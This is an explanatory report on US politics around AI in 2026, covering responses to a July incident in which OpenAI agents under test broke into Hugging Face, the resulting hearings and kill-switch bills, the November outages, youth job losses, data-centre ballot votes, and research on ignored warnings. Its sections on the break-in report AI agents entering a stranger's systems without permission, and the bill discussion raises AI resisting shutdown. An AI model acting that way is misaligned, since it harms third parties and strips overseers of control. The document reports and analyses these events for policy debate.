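In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay saying that models were outpacing the industry's safety measures and setting out a plan to develop them responsibly. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed. Altman promised to match one of Amodei's commitments, to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Evaluators with such access might have seen the messages in May, whereas METR's team arrived after the damage. METR has also proposed that companies log all such incidents and let outsiders investigate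 the worst, but these measures, like the promised access, depend on the companies keeping their word.

Later that month, Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. It includes internal and external safety audits, but the measures are largely voluntary, and Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

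### Hearings, bills and a lawsuit

In early September, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into the break-in. He gave OpenAI until October 1 to hand over internal messages and explain its decisions. According to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026), he called the company's conduct "reckless" and complained that the outside investigators had seen too little. Altman turned down an invitation to testify at the subcommittee's hearing on September 30.

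*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a hearing where speakers agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Hobbhahn, whose organisation had staged the insider trading test three years earlier, said of the recent incidents, "These are our warning shots." Hawley suggested that companies should pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, explained that criminal laws traditionally require proof that a person intended the crime, which makes them hard to apply when no one did. He urged Congress to consider making companies liable, without proof of fault, when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

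The senators also argued about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that censors the internet so heavily would let rogue agents run loose in its economy. Both could be right, because China could control agents strictly at home and still build more capable ones as fast as it can.

The day before the hearing, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". An injunction would mainly prohibit something OpenAI says it never intended.

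Congress had several bills to choose from and had passed none of them by early December.

| Measure | Date | Does it bind? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's new safeguards | From July | No, though they are costly | Adopted by OpenAI alone |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | July 23 | Only if it passes | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | September | Only if it passes | Blocked in the Senate |
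| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | After a June draft | Only if it passes | Under revision |
| Access for independent evaluators | September | No | A public promise |
| White House accord | September | No | Signed and voluntary |

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to build their systems so that people could shut them down in an emergency. Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would direct a federal standards agency to write guidelines for tracking agents and verifying who built them.

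The FRONTIER Act covers more of what went wrong at OpenAI, because it deals with outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, disagree about how far it should override state law. The original version would stop states from adding their own substantive rules on audits and incident reporting. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan now wants to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and may go ahead without Obernolte.

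The dispute matters because states have done more than Congress. California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Other states have been passing laws quickly. If Congress responded to the break-in with a weak national rule that replaced state laws, developers could have fewer obligations than before.

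The government can move faster when it already has the power to act. In June, a month before the break-in, the Commerce Department put export controls on two new Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) recounts. Officials who could issue an order did so within weeks, as they had with the pipeline rules in 2021. No agency had equally clear power over what a company's agents do during a test.

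Nearly five months after the break-in, Congress had not imposed any binding duty in response, so the federal government had not yet heeded this warning. That could change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers after winning the midterm elections. More than two dozen House members have formed a bipartisan caucus on AI safety that plans to investigate incidents quickly and advise Congress. But AP found no clear consensus on what a law should contain, and Trump, who could veto one, dislikes anything he thinks would slow the industry.

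### A kill switch that might not cover the break-in

The AI Kill Switch Act is the bill most closely tied to the events of July. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its part. They presumably drafted much of it beforehand, which would make it the kind of prepared response that the LessWrong checklist calls for.

The bill would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. They would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown. A company could pay up to $2 million a day for lacking the ability to shut its systems down and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at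 least $500 million in the previous year.

But on a plain reading, the bill might not have applied to the break-in that made it newsworthy. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and the break-in began inside a structured test. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and a model that OpenAI never offered to anyone carried out most of the break-in.

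A government lawyer could answer that the incident happened outside the test, because the agents had left it by the time they reached Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol was also on sale, although the version under test had fewer safeguards than the one customers used. The bill leaves the detailed definitions to CISA, which could settle the question either way.

The exemption makes some sense because developers have to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and they might run fewer tests if the government treated every simulated attack as an incident. Congress could avoid discouraging tests by exempting only incidents that stay inside them. The exemption would then not cover an agent that attacks a stranger's computer, whatever its instructions were.

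A better definition would still leave a second gap, because a switch helps only if someone knows when to press it. OpenAI easily stopped its agents once it understood what was happening, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended a week earlier. The 15-day deadline would not have helped either, since OpenAI disclosed the attack a day after making the connection. A duty to report what its staff saw in May and June might have helped, but those events also took place in training and testing.

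Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, has argued for mandatory monitoring instead of a shutdown mechanism because agents can't yet seize computers and resist being switched off. The July agents did seize computers, so only his point about resisting shutdown is still reassuring. He still seems to be right that monitoring would have helped more in this case. The argument for also having a shutdown mechanism is that later systems may be harder to stop, and it would be better to install one before anybody needs it.

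The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26. Lieu wanted a vote before the session ended on January 3. He has since won a post in the House Democratic leadership, so he will be better able to push for the bill if it has to be reintroduced.

### The November outages

In mid-November a series of American computer systems failed, and many people wondered whether AI was responsible. Microsoft's email and workplace services went down worldwide on November 12 for more than 24 hours. The next afternoon the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country for nearly five hours, the longest such halt since September 11, 2001. The disruption lasted three days and affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*. Over the following days JPMorgan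 Chase, Apple, United Airlines and the National Security Agency also had problems.

Kitson (2026), in *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages*, describes speculation about everything from malicious actors to "unchecked AI". The suspicion had some basis. Four months earlier, agents had broken into a major AI company without anyone's permission, and security firms were regularly finding hackers who used AI to run many attacks at once.

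The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee on November 18 that the outages were separate failures connected with maintenance and technical changes. Microsoft traced its outage to a software defect that had gone unnoticed since July, and said it had nothing to do with cyber activity or AI agents. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings* reports that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" in the ground stop.

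The evidence about the ground stop is fairly good. The FAA's network was swamped with about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. Staff helped to stabilise it by blocking two sites that were sending inconsistent data. At one of them, in Arkansas, the contractor L3Harris had been installing a router. On November 30 L3Harris said that two types of router were incompatible, and that a recent switch from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse. The maker of the new equipment disputes the blame, and the FAA had not independently confirmed L3Harris's explanation when KSL published *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*. But the dispute is about whose equipment failed, and L3Harris, which was facing questions from Congress, would have found it much more convenient to blame hackers.

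AI may have contributed to the outages indirectly, through the rush to patch software that followed Anthropic's announcement. Rediff's *Microsoft, FAA, bank outages unrelated, no hostile actor involved* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying that many institutions were taking systems down to patch newly identified vulnerabilities. Models such as Mythos had been finding flaws for months, and a hurried patch can break the system it is meant to protect. This explanation doesn't fit the two largest outages very well, though, since an old defect and a fibre upgrade seem to explain them.

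Nobody independent was available to check the affected organisations' explanations. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which used to investigate serious cyber incidents for the federal government, has had no members since the Trump administration dismissed them in January 2025. Hanson (2026) points out in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that the organisations have mostly had to investigate themselves. Their explanations may all be true, but people who already distrust these organisations have little reason to believe them.

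The outages could therefore add to the pressure for AI laws even though officials found no sign that AI had caused them. Giella's article on kill switches cites both the outages and rogue agents as reasons for public concern. Relying on this pressure is risky for people who want restraint on AI, however welcome it may seem. If campaigners blame AI for a faulty router, officials will find it easier to dismiss them when an AI agent really does ground planes.

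Attribution was easier in July because OpenAI had records of its agents and was willing to compare them with Hugging Face's. Attackers who ran a downloaded model on their own machines would not offer that help.

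## Job losses and the AI backlash of 2026

It is often hard to tell whether someone lost a job because of AI. A company that gives a junior employee's work to an AI system may hire fewer people the next year, and the graduates it turns away never learn why. Many Americans still turned against the AI industry in 2026. In that November's elections, voters most clearly rejected data centres, the warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run AI models.

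### Whether a labour upheaval has begun

The best evidence that one has begun comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly data from ADP, a payroll company, on between 3.5 million and 5 million American workers. They ranked occupations by exposure, an estimate of how many of a job's tasks a language model could do. Their main ratings came from GPT-4, and records of the work people give to Claude produced much the same pattern.

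OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown about 10% in the other three. The shortfall in exposed jobs, compared with keeping pace, was therefore

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%.

Almost half of that gap comes from growth in other jobs. Total employment in the age group fell only about 2%, and older workers in exposed occupations had no comparable shortfall.

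Employers reduced the number of young people in jobs exposed to AI mainly by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing them. Young workers left these jobs less often than before. Employment fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, and stayed flat or grew where they mostly use it as an assistant.

None of this amounts to an economy-wide labour upheaval, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress. Employment in their sample rose about 6% overall and about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. National unemployment was 4.2% at the time of the November elections, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). Young workers make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so these averages could hide serious problems for them, but so far AI has not visibly disrupted whole occupations or regions.

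The gap is growing, though more slowly than the headlines suggested. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and then 16%, using a method that adjusted for shocks to individual companies. On the simpler measure the researchers now prefer, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened by four points over the next eleven months.

### Remote work, interest rates and education

Most jobs exposed to AI are office jobs, so anything else that hurt office jobs after 2022 could look like an effect of AI. Remote work is one possible cause. Employers may not want to hire beginners whom nobody can train in person, or they may have realised that work done from home could be done more cheaply abroad.

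The data give this explanation only a little support. In the study's main comparison, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how much people in each occupation work from home reduced this to 15 points. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed interest rates instead. Adjusting for interest rates left the relative fall at 18 points, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

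Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved the effect to 9 points. With all three controls, the estimate was an 8-point fall, with a margin of error from a 19-point fall to a 3-point rise, so chance could explain the whole result. But controlling for education may also remove part of AI's effect. Language models are good at the written, formal knowledge that people learn at college, so AI may affect these jobs because they use that knowledge.

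The study has other weaknesses. Employment in exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, though it had roughly returned to its earlier pattern by November 2022. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which over-represent large companies. But researchers using other data have also found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

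Comparing occupations can show that young people did worse in jobs exposed to AI, but not that AI was the reason. Like the studies of the China shock, it also misses anything that raised or lowered employment everywhere. AI probably has reduced hiring of some young workers, because the alternative explanations, remote work and interest rates, don't obviously account for why older workers in the same jobs and occupations where AI mostly assists were spared. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the researchers describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

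### Help for workers

AI executives have forecast far worse. In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. His five years run until 2030, so an unemployment rate of 4.2% doesn't refute him, but it does mean that people who fear for their jobs are mostly reacting to predictions. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks such warnings added to a distrust of technology companies that began with social media.

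Several politicians have proposed measuring job losses from AI or funding help for workers. In November 2025 Josh Hawley and the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner introduced a Senate bill that would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor. Companies would decide for themselves whether AI was the cause, and one that only wanted to cut costs might blame AI because that looks better. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a fund Warner proposed in July that would use money raised from data centres for retraining, tuition and grants to employers who keep their staff. Warner is also working with Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, on a commission to recommend ways of supporting workers.

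Unions have bargained over AI at work. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Such limits may well help people whose jobs are at risk, but an AI developer could comply with all of them without changing how it builds or tests a frontier model.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would prohibit the release of superintelligent systems and pause work on advanced AI until the government had set up an agency to protect the public.

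Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI law uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Violators of the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. A new cabinet department would write safety rules and review models, and Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could legally release a superintelligent model.

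The bill focuses on loss of control, although Sanders is best known for campaigning on wages and inequality. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep running despite attempts at shutdown. OpenAI's agents had shown the second ability in July, and current models already help with AI research. A court would have to decide how much of each ability a system needs before the ban applies.

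Some newly elected Democrats support similar measures. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, has a plan that would also ban AI systems from designing more capable successors. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in the same state, campaigned mainly against local data centres, but he connected that grievance with the larger danger and called for a pause in AI development.

The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January, according to Lau and colleagues, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and President Trump could veto the bill if it passed. Landes also doubts that all Democrats would vote for 20-year sentences. Opponents reasonably argue that if the United States paused alone, other countries could catch up and the danger would be just as great.

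### How much AI mattered to voters

On November 3, 2026, Democrats took both houses of Congress, and pollsters reported very different results on whether AI had helped them. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. A week later Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, said that AI had come last among the things that drove people's votes in his firm's survey, at 1%.

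| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How large a factor data centres were in the vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |
| AP Voter Poll | Whether AI was a "crucial" factor | About 25% |
| Pew Research Center, before the election | Whether AI was "very important" to the vote | 44% |
| Cygnal, Buchanan's firm | What drove the vote | 1% AI |

These results are compatible. Voters can call any number of things a major factor, and in the AP's survey of roughly 100,000 voters, about nine in ten called the cost of living at least a major factor. Buchanan's result seems to come from a question that made people pick a single issue, and very few would pick AI over prices. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) falls between the two. Registered voters rated 16 issues separately, and AI came eleventh, far behind the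 economy at 84%.

Sources differ on what the NBC question covered. Nazzaro and Frazin describe it as a question about data centres, whereas Lau and colleagues and Crowell & Moring say it covered both AI and data centres. If it covered both, a parent worried about rogue agents and a pensioner worried about her electricity bill would have given the same answer, and the 56% would not show which worry moved more votes.

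Voters were unhappy with AI even if they voted on other issues. About six in ten told the AP that it would do more to hurt society than to help it. When Buchanan's firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. At a Newsweek discussion reported by Mills, Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control" and weren't angry about any specific thing AI had done.

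### The votes on data centres

Local ballots gave people a more direct way to object. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) counted 47 measures about data centres in ten states. Supporters of restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, the council had rezoned about 546 acres of farmland and other rural land for data centres in February. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still voted to reverse the rezoning.

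Other counts differ from Lundry's. Ballotpedia, an encyclopedia of American elections, found 41 contests, of which opponents of development lost one. Landes cites about 33 restrictive measures passing out of roughly 45, but the 33 probably leaves out some of the opponents' victories. Of Lundry's 47 measures, 13 would have allowed a data centre, and voters rejected them all. The other 34 would have imposed restrictions, and 33 of them passed.

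The opponents' one defeat came in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the town's 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an outside review and a public hearing for big industrial developments. The text did not mention data centres. Lundry notes that restrictions averaged 76% support where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% where it did not. Much of that difference comes from Harwood; without it, the second average rises to about 69%.

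Most of these votes took place where people were already debating a data centre, so the results could overstate national opposition. But national polls also found strong opposition. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) reports a CNBC poll in which 63% of voters did not want an AI data centre nearby and 13% did.

Democrats campaigned against data centres in the 2026 midterms. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown's advertisements called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio", and Brown won. The Republicans' own Senate campaign committee had called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" in a memo, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott announced a halt to new permits after years of courting the industry, and lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wanted a moratorium.

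How many votes data centres moved is hard to tell, because Republicans lost all over the country while inflation was 3.7%. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, yet still mostly voted Republican. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* found that opponents of data centres were more likely to back Democrats even after allowing for party, ideology and background, though some may have adopted their view from candidates they already liked. Politicians will probably be wary of the subject regardless, since Husted's party blamed data centres even before he lost.

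### Electricity bills, noise and jobs

Lundry thinks the election was about affordability, and that data centres were the part of it voters could see. Electricity prices came up often. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) lists them, along with water use and job creation, among the complaints that cut across party lines. A finished data centre employs few staff for its size, so a town may reasonably feel that it has to live with the noise while the money goes elsewhere. This complaint about job creation is different from a fear that AI will replace people.

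The August survey of 1,000 adults described in Talking Points Memo let people explain their opposition in their own words. Harm to the environment was mentioned by 28%, quality of life by 15%, distrust of AI and its makers by 13%, and the cost of utilities by only 10%. These results fit poorly with Lundry's account, though people who mentioned water or "energy issues" may have been thinking partly of their bills. They also fit poorly with the view that the votes are a revolt against dangerous technology, because local and environmental complaints came up about four times as often as distrust of AI. The published results have no separate category for lost jobs.

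Some campaigners disagree. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of being replaced by AI and losing their livelihoods. He has an interest in saying so, but the idea has some support. CBS News found that people who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while people who expected it to help were more open to them. People who already dislike AI may find a noisy data centre nearby harder to tolerate. But the finding doesn't show whether their dislike came from fears about jobs, fears about safety, or the data centre itself.

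Evidence that fear of losing a job makes people want limits on AI development is thin. In Baobao Zhang's experiments, learning about automation did not make workers keener on policies to prepare for it, which counts slightly against the idea. In 2026 the CNBC poll came closest to directly comparing views on AI development with views on data centres, at least among Trump's most loyal supporters. Nearly 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27% wanted a pause. But 40% would oppose a data centre within ten miles of their home, and 29% would support one. Many of them evidently objected to having a data centre nearby rather than to the technology, although 27% is a lot of support for a pause among people whose president rejects one.

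### Whether local limits slow dangerous AI

Voters who oppose data centres only because of the noise can still hinder the development of frontier models, which take enormous amounts of computing power to train. Truthout reported that more than 500 jurisdictions had approved moratoriums or bans before the midterms, and an editor at Gallup called local opposition a major hurdle for AI computing. If Hinojosa stops construction across Texas, companies will lose one of their favourite places to build.

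So far, AI companies seem able to cope with the restrictions on data centres. A company turned away by one Ohio village can try another county, state or country, though Trump has threatened to penalise American companies that build abroad. The restrictions also apply equally to data centres that would train AI systems capable of breaking into banks and those that would store holiday photographs. They may raise the cost of AI development and delay some of it, but they don't require anyone to test a model or keep control of it.

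Governments are mostly responding to the local complaints. Some states have ended tax breaks for new data centres or are trying to make them pay for their own power and use less water, PBS reports. Under a voluntary White House pledge, companies promise to cover more of their own energy costs. On November 9, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect households from paying for data centres' electricity. Its sponsors introduced it in September, the same month as the Sanders and Casar bill, which was still in committee.

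At the end of 2026, economic anger about AI was mostly limited to its local costs. A few politicians, such as Lawrence, had gone further, and voters who wanted a crackdown on AI companies might support them. But protecting households from higher bills could also weaken the opposition and make data centres easier to build, much as the 1963 test ban treaty reduced new fallout while nuclear testing continued underground.

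## Why warnings are ignored

In 2026 voters acted quickly against data centres near their homes, but Congress passed no law in response to AI agents that broke into a company. Researchers in several fields have tried to explain such differences. People find narrow escapes reassuring and forget past floods. Organisations get used to faults, and politicians gain more from disaster relief than from prevention. Competitors who know the danger may continue because they expect a rival to do so even if they stop.

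### Near misses that reassure people

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have run many of the experiments on near misses. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), they asked students, NASA staff and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure or a near miss. Participants gave the manager who escaped failure by chance about the same ratings as the successful one.

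In another experiment, which Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2011, people had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely sandstorm. All knew that such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Half also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Of these, three-quarters drove on, compared with 13% of the others. Both groups still put the risk at 40%, but those who knew of the earlier escapes were less bothered by it.

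A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret it. In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people take as a sign that the system held, from "vulnerable" ones, which they take as a sign that it almost failed. For example, if a hurricane turns away at the last moment, a homeowner can conclude that the town is safe or that it was lucky.

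Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, presented people with a hurricane threat. Those who had heard about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than those who had not heard about one. There was no such drop among people who had heard about a near miss with obvious signs of harm. The harmless near miss seems to have had this effect by making people more optimistic, since their general appetite for risk stayed the same.

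These are mostly decisions about imaginary storms and rovers, and the evidence from real hazards is mixed. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that this played only a minor part in people's decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Some studies of farmers found that a near miss made them more cautious and others found the opposite, according to *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*

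Research on warnings offers better support for the effect. After the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, residents who had escaped serious damage tended to assume that aftershocks would spare them too, according to *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*. *The Psychology of Riding it Out*, from the Center for Advanced Hindsight, cites work by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter on how people get used to false alarms. In a 2009 paper on tornadoes, the pair found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the false alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

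Finding a near miss reassuring is also sometimes reasonable. The rover's drivers knew the true risk, so past luck should not have affected their choice, but most people don't know it. Suppose you think a storm is equally likely to have a 40% or a 5% chance of wrecking the rover, and the rover then survives three storms. The chance of that is 22% (0.6³) if the risk is 40%, and 86% (0.95³) if it is 5%, so you should now think the lower figure is about four times as likely as the higher one. An engineer who knows from other evidence that the risk is high can reasonably see three narrow escapes, while a newcomer without that evidence can reasonably see three successes.

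### Flood insurance and fading memory

Even people who take a warning seriously may not stay worried for long. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance across the United States over 18 years, during which the president declared disasters for 643 floods. Ordinary home insurance there doesn't cover flooding, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy through a federal programme. A family's premium doesn't go up if its house floods. Most communities also have decades of flood records, so one more flood should change people's estimates of the risk very little.

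Yet the number of flood insurance policies per person jumped after a flood, peaked at about 9% above its usual level, and steadily declined. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer detect an effect. Cheap floods had as much effect as expensive ones. When a community flooded again, the number rose and fell in the same way.

People also bought more insurance in places that had stayed dry but received the same local television as a flooded community. The increase there was a third as large and lasted six years. Within a television market, the distance to the flood made no difference, and neither did whether the two places had similar flood histories. So people seem to have responded much more to how vividly they had heard about a flood than to what it implied about their own house.

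A short memory could explain why people worry more after a disaster and then stop worrying. Someone who knows of 5 floods in the last 50 years would put the annual chance at 10%, and another flood the next year would raise it to 6 in 51, or 12%. Someone who knows only about the last ten years, which had one flood, would also start at 10%, but the new flood would raise it to 2 in 11, or 18%. After ten years without a flood, the second person would know of none and have no reason left to worry.

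But Gallagher could not tell whether people forgot the flood or moved away, because he had only totals for each community and could not follow individual families. The rise in insurance faded faster in growing communities, which suggests that newcomers who had never seen the flood were part of the reason. Coverage can therefore fall back even if nobody forgets. Federal aid may also have affected insurance levels, because people who receive it must keep flood insurance, but it can't explain the rise in places that never flooded.

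The increase doesn't always fade, either. Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, studied one large storm and found that the increase disappeared after three years inside the official high-risk zone but was highly persistent just outside it. One plausible reason is that people outside the zone learned from the storm that they were at risk, while people inside already knew.

### Challenger and faults that become normal

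Staff can come to accept a fault even when their organisation keeps good records of it. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped from one of its booster rockets through a joint that two rubber rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had first found a damaged ring after a flight in November 1981.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers at NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, had investigated the O-ring damage each time, worked out a cause, and formally classed the damage as an acceptable risk. The next flight then came back safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement, and they compared any later damage with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and hardly anyone had to break a rule for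 it to happen. After a flight in April 1985, when one ring burned through and its backup was damaged too, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight. Vaughan rejected the conclusion, which many people had drawn, that NASA's managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential inquiry, criticised the reasoning behind these decisions. One ring had eroded by a third of its radius, and a test suggested that it would fail only if the erosion were three times as deep. Staff called this a safety factor of three. Feynman pointed out that the design did not allow for any erosion, so even a little showed that something was wrong. He compared a flight's safe return to surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

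Vaughan's account explains why people accepted the risk for years better than it explains the decision the night before the launch. Thiokol's engineers objected to launching in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that people could die. So there was some ordinary pressure from above as well as a gradual change in what everybody thought normal.

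NASA then made much the same mistake with the shuttle *Columbia*, which was fatally damaged at launch in 2003 when a piece of foam broke off and hit it. Foam had already struck shuttles on at least seven earlier launches, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. The staff had all heard about *Challenger*, which suggests that knowing about this kind of mistake is not enough to prevent it. But the problem isn't inevitable, since Madsen found that NASA recorded near misses better, and learned more from them, when its leaders emphasised safety.

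Other industries have similar trouble. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines improved their safety after their own and other airlines' accidents, but made changes after near misses only where the risk was obvious. Madsen still thought airlines paid more attention to near misses than any other industry, The Daily Universe reported in *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). Elsewhere, staff may not recognise a near miss. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* reports that in a survey of 349 nurses, 33% correctly identified a near miss and about half rarely or never reported them.

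### Policy windows and what voters reward

Governments can also fail to act when officials understand a danger well. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, draws on interviews he did in the late 1970s with people in and around the US government about health and transport policy. He thought problems, proposals and political moods each developed largely on their own, so a "policy window", or chance to act, opens only when the three happen to coincide. It may close within months because attention moves to something else, key officials leave, or people believe they have already dealt with the problem.

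Kingdon's theory fits the test ban and the 1962 drug law well, because proposals for both already existed. But it's hard to test, because we can say that a window opened if a law passes after a disaster, and that something was missing if none does. The theory is more useful as advice to have a proposal ready than as a forecast of which warnings will work.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States to find out which disasters change policy. An organised group of scientists and engineers wanted better preparation for earthquakes and could explain how to do it. Hurricanes had no comparable group at the time, so debate after a storm was mostly about relief. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for some 14 years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, and it passed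 a law within 17 months. Birkland compared only a few types of disaster, all in one country, and expert groups may form because of earlier disasters. Still, he gives a plausible reason why equally frightening events can have very different effects on policy.

Public attention to a problem usually fades whatever governments do. Anthony Downs described this "issue-attention cycle" in a 1972 essay on environmental politics. People discover a problem, become alarmed and feel confident they can solve it, then realise that solving it would be expensive and would require many of them to give something up. They get discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to another issue. Downs thought this was most likely when most people didn't suffer from the problem, when its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and when it stopped being exciting.

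Downs's essay is an argument rather than a systematic test. Environmental politics did not simply fade away, and Downs expected the agencies and programmes created during the excitement to outlast it and often do some good. American concern about nuclear weapons slumped after 1963, for example, but the test ban remained in force. A drop in public interest is therefore a poor measure of whether a warning worked.

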